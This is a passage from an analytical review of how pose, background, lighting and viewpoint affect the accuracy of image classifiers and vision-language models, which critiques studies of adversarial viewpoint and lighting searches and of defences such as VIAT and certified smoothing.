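Ibrahim and colleagues tested eleven networks pretrained on photographs, including ResNets, vision transformers, CLIP and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. They adapted each network to the 54 categories in two ways, using only images in which every factor had its standard value. Linear evaluation leaves the pretrained network unchanged and trains a single new layer on its output, while fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. They then tested the networks on new objects, first with standard values and then with one factor changed. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

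| Factor changed | Linear evaluation (from 72.3% correct) | Fine-tuning (from 82.7% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Background | 26.2 | 22.1 |
| Size | 22.7 | 20.2 |
| Position | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Colour of the light | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Changing the pose did the most damage to all eleven networks with both methods. After fine-tuning, coloured light did the least damage to all eleven.

The losses for light are too small to support further conclusions. Nearly all the standard-value accuracies in the paper's appendix are whole multiples of 1/54, which suggests that the baseline uses about one test picture per category. If so, each object counts for 1.9 points, and a loss of 2 or 3 points amounts to one or two objects, compared with more than 20 objects for pose.

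The networks saw only standard poses while they learned the 54 categories, but this does not seem to be the main reason for their sensitivity to other poses. CLIP had no such training, and changing the pose still halved its accuracy, though from a low baseline. A version trained on 2 billion pictures got 31.9 percent right both with standard values and with coloured light, compared with 26.8 percent on other backgrounds, 18.2 percent at other sizes and 15.9 percent in other poses.

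MAE was the one clear exception. After fine-tuning, it lost 14.6 points under coloured light, while the other ten networks lost an average of 2.1. It also lost 44.7 points when the background changed. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that its training caused these losses, because a network that has to fill in missing parts of a picture must retain information about colours and surroundings. With linear evaluation, MAE lost only 2.4 points under coloured light, but its starting score of 21.1 percent left little room for a drop.

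Four of the network types came in two versions, one pretrained on about 1 million photographs and the other on 14 million. The researchers describe the versions pretrained on 14 million as substantially more robust. The benefit for pose was small. The average loss after fine-tuning fell only from 50.4 to 47.7 points, and the vision transformer did not improve. Abbas and Deny found a stronger relationship between the amount of training data and robustness to pose, but their largest training sets had hundreds of millions or billions of pictures.

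### Can pixel edits explain the order?

Ibrahim and colleagues offer a hypothesis about why the factors differ so much. Training with altered copies of photographs can prepare a network for coloured light and new positions, because shifting an image's colours or shifting it sideways imitates those changes well. They argue that such edits can't imitate changes in pose, background and size, which all require 3D manipulation of the object.

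This is convincing for pose, because no such edit can reveal the far side of an object. It also fits the results on OOD-CV, where altering the training images did not help with new poses.

The argument is weaker for background and size. Someone can paste a cut-out object onto another photograph, or paste it at half the size, without knowing its 3D shape. Ibrahim and colleagues' images are themselves rendered objects placed on top of photographs. Their hypothesis works better if it concerns the edits that training usually includes rather than all possible edits. Developers routinely shift colours and crop pictures but less often replace backgrounds.

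Another experiment in the paper suggests that the networks had not become insensitive to the colour of light. The researchers repeated the training with 5 percent of the objects shown under varied light and the rest under standard light. This unexpectedly raised the loss of accuracy under varied light from about 2 points to nearly 40. The loss also rose with linear evaluation, which leaves the pretrained network unchanged. The new layer on top of CLIP got 77.8 percent right in standard light and 39.6 percent in varied light. If CLIP's output had been the same under every colour of light, no layer trained on it could have produced such a difference. The output must still contain information about the light, which the new layer had learned to use.

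A likely reason is that almost all the training pictures with coloured light showed the same few objects. The layer could then use a green tint to identify one particular toaster. Varying the light for more of the objects removed most of the problem.

When the light varied for only half of the categories, the gap between these categories and the others after fine-tuning was 49.7 points for coloured light, not far below the 60.3 points for pose. A green tint in such a training set carries information about the label, because only 27 of the 54 categories ever appear with one. Light therefore no longer meets Achille and Soatto's strict definition of a nuisance. So the small losses in the first table depend on training pictures in which colour gave no clue to the category. A collection of web photographs could easily violate that condition, for instance if most of its microphones appear under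 stage lights.

Variety in training helped more slowly for pose. Even when half of each object's training pictures showed it in non-standard poses, a large gap remained. Training with varied positions also made networks more robust to coloured light, and vice versa, and this effect was stronger than for any other pair of factors. Varying one other factor did little to make networks more robust to pose.

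The pixel-edit hypothesis still needs a direct test. A researcher could train two copies of the same network, one with colour shifts and one without, and compare their losses under coloured light. The eleven networks differ in too many other ways to serve as that comparison.

### A conflicting result on PUG: ImageNet

The per-factor results in *PUG* appear to reverse the order. All eleven models in the main comparison were least accurate on the light factor, with accuracies from 3.3 to 19.1 percent. The table shows six of these models.

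| Model | Object yaw (%) | Object roll (%) | Size (%) | Background (%) | Light (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 56.9 | 34.2 | 52.9 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 38.0 | 22.9 | 35.7 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| ViT-Large | 52.4 | 28.4 | 46.4 | 34.6 | 8.9 |
| DINOv2 | 47.5 | 28.5 | 43.1 | 30.9 | 6.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 400 million pictures | 51.8 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 33.0 | 4.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 2 billion pictures | 43.8 | 21.8 | 42.2 | 26.0 | 3.3 |

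These are accuracies and not losses, and the lighting images show the objects in an opera house while the pose and size images show them on salt flats. The figures themselves reveal that the setting matters a great deal. White is one of the seven lights. If the last model averages 3.3 percent over all seven, its accuracy under white light can be at most

7 × 3.3 = 23.1 percent

and it reaches that only if it fails on every picture in the other six colours. The same model got 43.8 percent right across six angles of yaw on the salt flats, most of them non-standard. So at least 20 points of the difference have nothing to do with coloured light. The same calculation for the larger CLIP model gives a ceiling of 30.1 percent, compared with 51.8 percent for yaw.

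The calculation sets no useful limit on the effect of coloured light for Swin and the ResNet-50, and coloured light may account for most of their low scores. Publishing their accuracy under white light alone would show whether it does, and the images needed for this already exist.

*PUG* also reports no statistically significant relationship between a model's accuracy on ImageNet photographs and its accuracy on any of the factors. The two may still be related, because *PUG* tested so few models that even the correlation of 0.53 for light was not significant.

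### What changes when the light changes

The other reason for the conflict is that "lighting" covers several different changes. In a simple renderer, the brightness of a point on a surface in each of the three colour channels is

I = k · L · max(0, cos θ) · v + h

where k is the share of that colour that the surface reflects and L is the strength of the lamp in that colour. The angle θ lies between the direction the surface faces and the direction of the lamp. The number v is 1 if the lamp's light reaches the point and 0 if the point is in shadow, and h is the highlight, the mirror-like reflection on a glossy surface.

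Changing the lamp's colour or strength alters L, and the highlight h changes in proportion. If one distant lamp lights the scene, L is the same everywhere, so multiplying each colour channel of the image by a constant has nearly the same effect. Moving the lamp changes θ, v and h by different amounts at each point, depending on the object's shape and whatever stands between it and the lamp, so pixel edits can't reproduce the change without information about the scene.

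A change in the colour of the light can by itself be mild or severe. Suppose a cabbage leaf reflects 20 percent of red light, 60 percent of green and 20 percent of blue. Under a warm lamp with red, green and blue strengths of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, the leaf's values are 0.20, 0.48 and 0.12, and it still looks green. Under a pure red lamp, its values are 0.20, 0 and 0, so it looks dark red and two of the network's three input channels are empty. PUG: ImageNet uses coloured lights of this extreme kind. In Ibrahim and colleagues' images, the background is a photograph that presumably keeps its own colours when the spotlight changes, which would make the change less drastic.

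Two of the studies described earlier also varied the light. The table compares them with the two above.

| Study | Colour | Strength | Position of the light | How it chose the settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcorn and colleagues | Fixed | Three levels | Fixed, overhead | In advance | 2.3 points between levels for the median object |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Varied | Fixed | Fixed | In advance | 2 to 3 points lost |
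| *PUG* | Pure colours | Not separately | Not recorded | In advance | 3 to 19 percent correct, in a harder setting |
| Madan and colleagues | Varied | Not separately | Varied | By search | Failures near 25 to 65 percent of correctly classified images |

The one study in the table that moved the lights reported a higher failure rate than those that changed colour or brightness. But it also searched for failures, and a search finds more failures than a fixed list of conditions, whatever it varies. Either difference could explain the higher rate, so these results don't show that the position of the light matters more than its colour or brightness. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could run the same search several times on the same scenes, changing only the colour, only the brightness or only the position of the lights.

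The matched pictures in *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning* could measure the total effect of a change in lighting, but not the separate effects of colour, strength and direction, because all three change together.

For all seven of their networks, Madan and colleagues' search found failures more often when it moved the camera than when it changed the lights. However, the camera and lighting searches had different numbers of parameters and different ranges, and no one can say how many degrees of camera movement equal a given change in a lamp. Every ranking of pose against light has this problem, including Ibrahim and colleagues'. For example, turning an object through every angle alters the image far more than running a spotlight through every hue, though both changes cover their full ranges.

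### Searching for harmful light in photographs

In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) searched for lighting that makes vision-language models fail on real photographs. They call their method the Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA).

ITA describes the light as a small number of soft, round spots. Spot i has a centre pᵢ in the picture, an intensity Iᵢ and a radius rᵢ, and the light at any point z is the sum

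F(z) = Σᵢ Iᵢ · exp(−|z − pᵢ|² / (2rᵢ²))

A spot has 61 percent of its full intensity at one radius from its centre and 14 percent at two radii. The main experiments use three spots with radii of 10 to 50 pixels. Each spot has four adjustable numbers, so the search adjusts twelve in total.

A diffusion model called IC-Light then generates a new version of the photograph under this light. The spots lie in the plane of the picture, so the twelve numbers don't specify how far a lamp is in front of the object or behind it. IC-Light has to infer the object's shape from the photograph and generate suitable shading and shadows. The resulting light may look plausible, but the method doesn't provide scene parameters that someone could use to recreate it in a renderer or a studio.

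The search uses CMA-ES, which tries 20 settings per round for up to 200 rounds, or up to 4,000 relit versions of one photograph. It looks for settings that lower the model's confidence in the correct label, with two penalties. The first grows as the relit picture becomes less similar to the original, measured by another network's internal features, and discourages pictures that are nearly black or washed out. The second grows when two spots are closer than a set distance, because otherwise all three might merge into one.

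Liu and colleagues tested CLIP-type models on 300 photographs from 30 categories of the COCO dataset, with 80 category names to choose from. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its third column is for an earlier method that adds shadows to the picture.

| Model | Original | Added shadow | Random light | Searched light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 84 | 71 | 46 |
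| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 79 | 67 | 51 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 82 | 81 | 64 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 95 | 93 | 84 |

Random light alone caused between a third and two thirds of each model's total loss. A 26-point loss without any search is far larger than the 2 or 3 points lost to coloured light in Ibrahim and colleagues' test, which supports the view that the placement of light matters more than its colour.

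Some of the loss in accuracy may come from IC-Light itself, though. GPT-4o rated the naturalness of the pictures on a four-point scale, and the originals averaged 3.65. The randomly relit pictures scored between 2.2 and 2.6, and those from the search scored about 2.1 to 2.2. A model that redraws a photograph to change its lighting can also alter the texture of a cat's fur or the edge of a cup. A good control would be to relight each photograph with IC-Light under lighting close to the original and measure how much accuracy drops.

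Ratings fell only slightly between random and searched light, by at most 0.45 points, while OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by another 25 points. So the search probably found lighting that is difficult for the model, not just the most badly damaged pictures.

In a separate test, the attack succeeded most often with two light spots, so adding more does not necessarily make it stronger. Every spot must have an intensity of at least 0.5, so the search cannot turn a third spot off, and that spot can brighten parts of the picture where darkness would help the attack more.

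AdvDreamer, developed by some of the same researchers, allows a rough comparison with pose. Random 3D changes to the object lowered OpenCLIP's score by 35 points, and changes found by search lowered it by 80. For lighting, the drops were 26 and 51 points, so pose did more harm in both cases. The two methods used different photographs, category names and generative models, and had different limits on how far a picture could change. The comparison is still more useful than most because both methods use photographs and the same type of search.

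Liu and colleagues also tested the relit pictures on six models that write text, including LLaVA-1.6 and InstructBLIP. They used the pictures that had fooled each model's CLIP-type encoder, rather than attacking the models directly, and GPT-4 judged the results. Caption scores fell by 10 to 16 points, and accuracy on questions about the pictures fell by 20 to 26 points. OpenFlamingo did worst, falling from 45 to 19 percent correct. Random lighting lowered the six models' accuracy on the same questions by 3 to 15 points.

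InstructBLIP lost 24 points when answering questions, although its encoder, EVA-CLIP, was the most robust of the four and lost only 14 points when naming objects. Questions can concern details that naming an object doesn't require, such as colours or the time of day, and the correct answers to some of these questions may change with the light. If the answer key stays the same, the model loses points for describing the new picture accurately. All six models are also several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how much current models would lose.

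### When darkness hides the answer

Low light can make a test unfair by hiding what the model is asked about, just as turning a mug can hide its handle. If a person stands in a field at midnight and the picture is too dark for anyone to see them, "no" is a reasonable answer to whether a person is visible. *SynDORBench* is unusual because its labels account for this.

The dataset contains 54,864 questions and answers about rendered outdoor scenes. The camera takes one of eight positions around the person, at one of four elevations and one of three distances (5.4, 10.8 or 23 metres). The light corresponds to morning, noon, evening or midnight. The three daytime settings move the sun, which changes the direction and length of the shadows, and midnight removes most of the light. Another set of night pictures imitates night-vision camera output.

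The researchers collected 2,000 human judgements of which people are visible at night. They trained a classifier to predict these judgements from measures such as how much the person differs from the surroundings in brightness and colour and how clear the outline is. They kept 400 of the judgements aside to check the classifier, and used it to label the remaining night pictures. A lighting benchmark for objects could use the same procedure to exclude renders that are too dark for anyone to see the object.

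The researchers tested 16 open vision-language models with up to 8 billion parameters, GPT-4o mini and the object detector YOLO11x. From the shortest distance to the longest, average accuracy fell from 84.7 to 71.8 percent for the larger open models (6 to 8 billion parameters) and from 73.9 to 50.3 percent for YOLO11x. These main results average over all times of day and camera positions, so they don't show whether light or viewpoint affects accuracy more. The researchers attribute YOLO11x's low accuracy at 5.4 metres partly to uneven light and low contrast. This is plausible, but it can't be inferred from figures that combine all lighting conditions.

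The accuracies are also hard to interpret because the mix of correct answers seems to change with distance. The paper reports a second measure, macro-F1, which averages a score for the "yes" cases with a score for the "no" cases and gives both equal weight. A model that always answers "yes" when a share p of the pictures contains a visible person has

accuracy = p and macro-F1 = p / (1 + p)

At 5.4 metres, Gemma 3 4B had the highest accuracy of all, 94.7 percent, and a macro-F1 of 50.4 percent. This was hardly better than a program that always answers "yes", which would have a macro-F1 of 48.6 percent if "yes" were correct 94.7 percent of the time.

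The paper states that both measures consistently fall as the distance grows. But in its table, macro-F1 rose from 57.2 to 59.6 percent for the larger open models and from 46.1 to 48.7 percent for the smaller ones. This is probably because more people are invisible at long range, so a model that tends to answer "yes" has lower accuracy there even if it sees just as well. The same problem would affect a comparison of noon with midnight. To measure the effect of light on perception, a benchmark needs the same proportion of "yes" and "no" cases at each time of day, or a score that doesn't depend on the proportion.

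### Cameras and lights in robot tests

*LIBERO-Plus* changes both the camera and the light for models that control a simulated robot arm. The models failed far more often after the camera moved than after the light changed, which is the same order as in Ibrahim and colleagues' results. This is stronger evidence about lighting than the tests of colour alone, because the lighting changes include direction, highlights and shadows.

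But a robot can also fail for another reason when the camera moves. To pick up a mug, it has to convert the mug's position in the image into an arm movement, and the correct conversion depends on where the camera is. After the camera moves, a mug in the centre of the image may be ten centimetres to the left of where it would have been before, so a model could recognize the mug perfectly and still miss it. Changing the lighting doesn't affect this conversion. Recognition errors therefore explain only part of the large effect that moving the camera has on robots.

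Which factor causes more errors in practice also depends on how often each one changes. A fixed camera in a warehouse, for example, may see every crate from the same angle while the light from a skylight changes throughout the day. Suppose an unusual viewpoint raises a model's error rate by 40 points and unusual light raises it by 5. If 1 percent of a robot's pictures have an unusual viewpoint and 30 percent have unusual light, the viewpoint adds 0.4 points to the overall error rate and the light adds 1.5.

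## Why most 3D datasets serve attack, and what defence needs

Knowing which viewpoints and lights cause errors is useful in practice only if developers can stop their models from making them. *Catastrophic Child's Play* (Ho, Leung and colleagues, 2019) argued that preventing these errors is much harder than causing them. An attacker needs only a few well-chosen images, which even a child can produce by turning an object in front of a camera. Removing the weakness requires making a great many images of turned objects and adding them to the training set.

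The 3D datasets described below only partly fit the pattern this imbalance would suggest, in which researchers build most datasets to attack models and only a few to train or test defences.

### How much data a defence needs

Suppose a researcher renders an object from 24 azimuths and 7 elevations under 5 lights. That takes

24 × 7 × 5 = 840

renders. An attacker can stop at the first one that the model gets wrong. A developer who wants to train a classifier on 100 categories, with 100 objects in each, needs

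840 × 100 × 100 = 8.4 million

renders. On 64 GPUs that each render one image per second, this would take about a day and a half, so the rendering is affordable. Finding 10,000 objects is harder, since PUG: ImageNet has only 724. If choosing, checking and labelling each object took an hour, the job would keep one person busy for about five years.

The developer could render each object in 50 random settings instead of all 840, reducing the total to 500,000 images. Cutting the number of objects would be a worse way to shrink the dataset, because extra renders of the same mug add little information about other mugs.

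A defender also needs more objects than an attacker to support a claim. As with random settings, if a model doesn't fail on any of 100 new objects, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. Getting this limit below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 objects, and the researcher has to search for failures on each one.

The test objects must be absent from the training set, or a model could pass by learning how particular mugs look from below. Alcorn and colleagues trained a network on adversarial poses, but according to Ruan and colleagues, it became more robust only on the objects it had trained on.

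The developer also has to hold back some poses and lights to find out whether the model is robust outside its training range. In the example, holding back 6 azimuths, 2 elevations and 1 light leaves

18 × 5 × 4 = 360

settings for training. Of the other 480 settings, only 12 are new in all three respects, and 468 mix new values with familiar ones. If the developer also holds back 20 of the 100 objects in each category, just 2.88 million of the 8.4 million renders remain for training.

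### Datasets used to test attacks

AttackScenes is the clearest case of a dataset made for attackers. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, built it to compare clothing patterns designed to hide the wearer from a detector. Earlier groups had tested such patterns in settings that others could not reproduce. AttackScenes has 20 virtual scenes, half indoors and half outdoors, each with 18 cameras and three light levels, so two patterns can be compared under the same 1,080 conditions.

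The same conditions would work just as well for comparing two detectors. A researcher could dress the virtual people in one pattern and test a detector before and after defensive training. Twenty scenes are too few to train a detector, but they could help to judge a defence, even though Huang and colleagues intended them for attacks.

In *MeshAdv*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) used 3D models in seven categories from PASCAL3D+, a dataset that other researchers had made for studying recognition and pose, and which also provided the poses for OOD-CV. For each category, they chose 72 combinations of camera and light in which the classifiers recognized the unaltered objects. They then made small changes to an object's shape or surface colours until a classifier gave a particular wrong label. This worked in at least 98.6 percent of cases, even for the hardest target categories. So 504 renders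 of objects from an existing dataset were enough for a convincing attack.

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, also reused existing material, with 59 scenes from CO3D and 28 from Waymo, a collection of driving scenes. They reconstructed each scene in 3D from its photographs, attached an adversarial patch (a printed pattern that misleads a model) to an object, and rendered the result from many angles and distances. Their main measurement is the patch's operational envelope,

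E = {θ : the attack succeeds under θ}

where θ describes the camera's direction, its position relative to the object and its lens. Patches often worked from the view for which Yuan and Zhang had designed them and failed outside a narrow range around it.

Yuan and Zhang checked the method against photographs of seven real scenes. Its attack success rates agreed with those in the photographs to 99.3 percent, compared with 93.5 percent for the usual shortcut of pasting a warped patch onto a flat image. They point out that a defender can use the same envelope to measure how robust a model is to the patch. Lighting is not part of θ, so the envelope does not show whether a patch that works at noon still works at dusk.

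In all three projects, the researchers altered an object and used viewpoint or lighting as test conditions. In ImageNet-V, by contrast, the objects are unaltered and the viewpoint itself causes the failure. AttackScenes is the only one of the three that introduced new 3D scenes for attackers. Three examples can't establish what most datasets are for, so this section's title describes a tendency at best. A proper count would require deciding which datasets belong to the area and whether to classify them by their makers' purpose or by their later use.

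### Turning an attack into training data

Any attack that a computer can carry out also produces training data, since every image the model gets wrong comes with its correct label. Ho and colleagues describe the result as an arms race, in which developers add the images from each new attack to the training set and attackers then look for one that still works. They accept that training on these images makes most attacks much less effective.

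*Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) used a differentiable renderer and 3D models from ShapeNet to apply standard pixel attacks to scene parameters, mainly rotation. The VGG-16 network's accuracy fell from 98.6 percent on ordinary renders to 48.5 percent under the most harmful attack. Random rotations of up to 43 degrees in either direction lowered it to 58.2 percent.

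Jain and colleagues report that training on the renders found by search also made networks more robust to failures generated by every method in the study, including methods not used to produce the training images. They report no loss of accuracy on ordinary renders.

Finding useful training images doesn't always require a search. The network recognized 97 percent of ordinary bus renders, but only 4 percent after random rotations of up to 17 degrees and none after a search. Settings spread evenly over the wider range of rotations lowered overall accuracy more than any of the searches did. Searching is mainly useful for finding failures close to the original pose and with fewer images.

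According to Ho and colleagues, turning a real object breaks the cycle of attack and defence because a computer can't realistically generate the new view. This argument was more convincing in 2019 than it is now. A NeRF can render new views from ordinary photographs, and AdvDreamer needs only one photograph, although its images contain errors. Searching for viewpoints that fool a model has also become much faster. Ruan and colleagues report that ViewFool takes eight hours per object on one GPU, while their own GMVFool takes three minutes. At those rates, 1,000 objects would take 333 days with ViewFool and about two days with GMVFool.

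### Photographs from a drone

Ho and colleagues did not just argue that defence is difficult. They also built a dataset for testing defences. They flew a drone around 20 objects in each of 23 ImageNet categories, stopped it at 8 positions around each object and took 30 photographs at each stop, for a total of

460 × 8 × 30 = 110,400

photographs. The drone moved slightly as it hovered, so the 30 photographs from one position differ a little, which the researchers call camera shake. In each category, 16 objects are for training defences and 4 are for attacks.

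They used human judgements to exclude unfair views. A person saw a frontal photograph of an object for 750 milliseconds, counted coloured dots as a distraction, then saw a second photograph and said whether it showed the same object. People said yes for 91.6 percent of pairs that differed only by camera shake and 81.5 percent of pairs that differed in pose. The attack used only accepted pairs. This is a weaker check than asking people to name the object, because they could match two views of a red telephone by colour without recognizing the second as a telephone.

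The table gives the average accuracy of AlexNet, ResNet-34 and VGG-16 after training on different images, without any other defence.

| Training images | Camera shake (% correct) | Changed pose (% correct) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 73.7 | 47.2 | 26.5 |
| Drone photographs, frontal only | 82.0 | 63.7 | 18.3 |
| Drone photographs, all 8 positions | 87.1 | 79.1 | 8.0 |

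Accuracy on changed poses rose by 31.9 points from the first row to the last, and all the test objects were new to the networks. About half of the rise came from frontal photographs, which don't show the other poses but presumably helped because they have the same look as the test images. The other seven positions added 15.4 points, though they also made the training set eight times as large.

Networks trained on real photographs from all eight positions reached 79.1 percent accuracy on changed poses. They still did worse on changed poses than under camera shake, so collecting real photographs is an incomplete defence, but it worked much better than the paper's summary suggests. The paper concludes that even this defence fails, because the best accuracy on changed poses is only 63.3 percent. That figure is the average of three rows of results, two of which describe networks that saw no drone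 photographs of other poses.

Ho and colleagues also tested eight other defences that alter the training images, including planar rotation, blur, colour changes and adversarial pixel noise. Averaged over the three training sets, none did better on changed poses than ordinary training. This agrees with the results on OOD-CV, where similar methods helped with weather and texture but not with pose.

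For networks trained on frontal drone photographs, accuracy on changed poses fell from 63.7 to 49.3 percent when the researchers chose the most harmful of just five photographs instead of a random one. They compared random and worst-case attacks only for these networks and the ones trained on ImageNet, so the 79.1 percent has no matching worst-case figure.

### A dataset that separates training and test ranges

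*Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations* (Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLEVR-Singles specifically to test defences. Each render shows a single block, and the model must name its colour from eight options. The block's shape, size, material and position vary without affecting the answer. In the harder of two tests, the model trains on metal and rubber blocks in the northern half of the scene and is tested on blocks in the southern half.

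The defence by Gokhale and colleagues uses an image generator to change these attributes in the training pictures. It looks for pictures that differ as much as possible from the originals but keep the same colour. In the harder test, this raised accuracy from 59.9 to 69.5 percent, compared with 65.5 percent for the best earlier method. When they pushed the generator too far from the originals, it sometimes drew several blocks in different colours, which made the label wrong. Generated training images therefore need the same kind of fairness check as test images.

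CLEVR-Singles is one of the few datasets in this area that test a defence outside the range of its training data. But it doesn't vary rotation or lighting, and recognizing the colour of a block is much easier than recognizing a mug from below. So it is more useful as an example of how to split a dataset than as evidence about the failures described in earlier sections.

### Training on the worst viewpoints

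*Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* introduced VIAT, the most developed defence against changes in viewpoint. The researchers also built a dataset for it, IM3D, with ten objects in each of 100 ImageNet categories, nine for training and one for testing. They rendered each object from many sides and trained a NeRF on the images.

In slightly simplified form, VIAT solves

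min over W of Σᵢ max over qᵢ of { E[L(f(Rᵢ(v)), yᵢ)] + λ·H(qᵢ) }

where W is the list of the classifier's weights, Rᵢ renders object i, and v is a viewpoint drawn from the distribution qᵢ. The part in braces is ViewFool's objective, so the inner problem of this adversarial training is a search for bad viewpoints.

GMVFool, the search inside VIAT, mixes 15 Gaussian distributions, each with its own centre, width and weight, to cover several bad regions at once. If an object has fewer than 15 bad regions, some of the distributions overlap or fade away during the search.

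VIAT begins training with a full search for bad viewpoints on every object. In each of the 60 rounds that follow, it updates the viewpoints for only one randomly chosen object per category and keeps the old ones for the rest. It then renders images from these viewpoints, mixes them with ImageNet photographs in a ratio of 1 to 32, and trains the classifier on the mixture.

As training went on, the search found less varied viewpoints, and the classifier began to overfit to them. The remedy is to use another object's viewpoints half of the time. Both objects must be from the same category, such as two sofas, because the bad regions tend to be similar within a category.

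The table gives the accuracy of two classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on renders from GMVFool's adversarial viewpoints. In every row after the first, the training data includes renders as well as photographs.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs (%) | ResNet-50, adversarial views (%) | ViT-B/16, photographs (%) | ViT-B/16, adversarial views (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.6 | 9.0 | 92.9 | 29.1 |
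| Ordinary views added | 85.8 | 19.3 | 92.8 | 46.5 |
| Random views added | 85.8 | 33.5 | 92.8 | 67.3 |
| VIAT with ViewFool | 85.7 | 58.8 | 92.7 | 82.0 |
| VIAT with GMVFool | 85.7 | 59.6 | 92.6 | 83.1 |

VIAT raised accuracy on adversarial viewpoints by more than 50 points for both classifiers, with almost no loss on photographs. In the middle rows, training on renders of ordinary views added 10 points for the ResNet-50 and 17 for the ViT-B/16. Because these renders contain no unusual viewpoints, some of the gain is probably due to familiarity with renders. Training on random views, which need no search, produced about half of the ResNet-50's total gain and 71 percent of the ViT-B/16's.

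Searching added another 26 and 16 points, which is substantial. The benefit of using 15 Gaussians instead of one is less certain, because the gain was about 1 point on these viewpoints and 3 to 5 points on viewpoints found by ViewFool, and the test set has only 100 objects.

The researchers don't say in their description of the test whether they ran the search again on each trained classifier. If they searched only on the original classifier, a trained classifier might have other bad viewpoints that the test missed. They also give one range of viewpoints for both training and testing, so the results are evidence about new objects within a familiar range.

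### The ImageNet-V+ benchmark

ImageNet-V+ has about 100,000 renders of IM3D's 1,000 objects, ten times as many images as ImageNet-V. Ruan and colleagues created it by running GMVFool against a ViT-B/16. The best of 40 classifiers with ordinary training scored only 29.4 percent. Classifiers trained with AugMix or adversarial pixel noise also did poorly.

After training with VIAT, ViT-B/16's score rose from 11.8 to 75.5 percent, and that of Swin-B, another transformer, rose from 24.0 to 79.3 percent. Five convolutional networks gained much less, between 14 and 24 points. But these scores don't measure performance on new objects, since about nine tenths of the objects in the benchmark seem to come from VIAT's own training set. The images are also a fixed set that GMVFool found by attacking a single model. A fairer score would use only the 100 held-out objects, which should supply about 10,000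 images.

The benchmark is more informative about models that never trained on IM3D. The largest version of BLIP-2, a vision-language model, scored 83.8 percent on IM3D's usual range of views and 57.9 percent on ImageNet-V+. CLIP with a ViT-L/14 encoder fell from 76.2 to 48.5 percent. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, and the search targeted neither of them.

### How much of the gain carries over to photographs

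VIAT's training views are all renders, so the paper also tests the ResNet-50 on other datasets, keeping only the categories that overlap with IM3D. All the datasets in the table contain photographs or pictures of artworks except ImageNet-V, which contains renders. OOWL is a version of the drone photographs that Ho and colleagues took.

| Test set | Photographs only (%) | Random renders added (%) | VIAT (%) | Gain from VIAT (points) |
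|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V | 28.2 | 32.8 | 39.0 | 10.8 |
| MIRO | 57.4 | 58.8 | 65.9 | 8.5 |
| ObjectNet | 35.9 | 36.0 | 37.4 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 45.1 | 45.1 | 46.5 | 1.5 |
| CO3D | 64.7 | 64.9 | 66.0 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 19.0 | 18.7 | 20.3 | 1.3 |
| OOWL | 51.4 | 51.2 | 52.1 | 0.7 |

A gain of 50 points on renders thus shrinks to 1 or 2 points on most photographic sets. Even those gains may have little to do with viewpoint, because accuracy rose no more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and toys and wasn't designed to vary viewpoint.

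MIRO provides the best evidence that VIAT helps with real changes in viewpoint. It shows 120 objects from viewpoints all around a sphere, while the photographs in CO3D and OOWL cover a narrower range. A defence against extreme viewpoints can help more when the test includes them. But MIRO has only 12 categories, and the comparison used only those that overlap with IM3D, so the result depends on few objects.

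The VIAT paper also reports tests on videos of five kinds of object from Objectron, a collection filmed in everyday surroundings. The gains ranged from 0.5 points for shoes to 5.5 for cameras, with an average of 2.3. Accuracy on mugs rose from 97.7 to 99.1 percent, close to the maximum.

Training on photographs gave a much larger gain, 31.9 points, on Ho and colleagues' drone images. But they trained and tested their networks on the same kind of drone photographs, while VIAT's training included none. To compare the two defences properly, a researcher would have to train a network with each and test both on photographs from a third source.

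### What a certificate guarantees

Tests can find failures but can't prove that there are none. Ruan and colleagues therefore developed ViewRS, which gives a statistical guarantee for a small region of viewpoints. It replaces the classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which averages f's answers over random viewpoints near v:

g(v) = E[f(R(v + ε))]

where ε is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose the most common label has probability p. That label remains the smoothed classifier's answer for every change of viewpoint smaller than

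r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The reason is that a small movement of v shifts the cloud of random viewpoints only slightly. Most of the old cloud overlaps with the new one, so a label with a clear majority can't lose it. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the radius r is 0.128, but with p = 0.6 it is only 0.025.

ViewRS measures each viewpoint parameter relative to its permitted range. A radius of 0.1 allows turns of up to 3, 18 and 7 degrees about the three axes, along with small shifts of the camera. The radius limits the combined change, so a turn can reach its maximum only if no other parameter changes. If all six parameters change by the same relative amount, each can change by only 0.1/√6, or about 0.041, and the largest turns shrink to about 1, 7 and 3 degrees.

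VIAT raised the ResNet-50's average certified radius from 0.105 to 0.150 and its certified accuracy from 41 to 77 percent. For the ViT-B/16, the radius rose from 0.167 to 0.201 and the accuracy from 78 to 94 percent. Ruan and colleagues estimated p from 1,000 random renders of each object, with at most a 0.1 percent chance that a certificate is wrong.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and to the NeRF of the object. The smoothed classifier averages over surrounding views, which a single photograph of a real mug can't supply. The certified regions are also centred on each object's usual viewpoint, so a mug could have a valid certificate while the classifier fails on it from below. ViewRS is therefore more useful for comparing models near ordinary views than for protecting a deployed system.

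### New objects, new ranges and new searches

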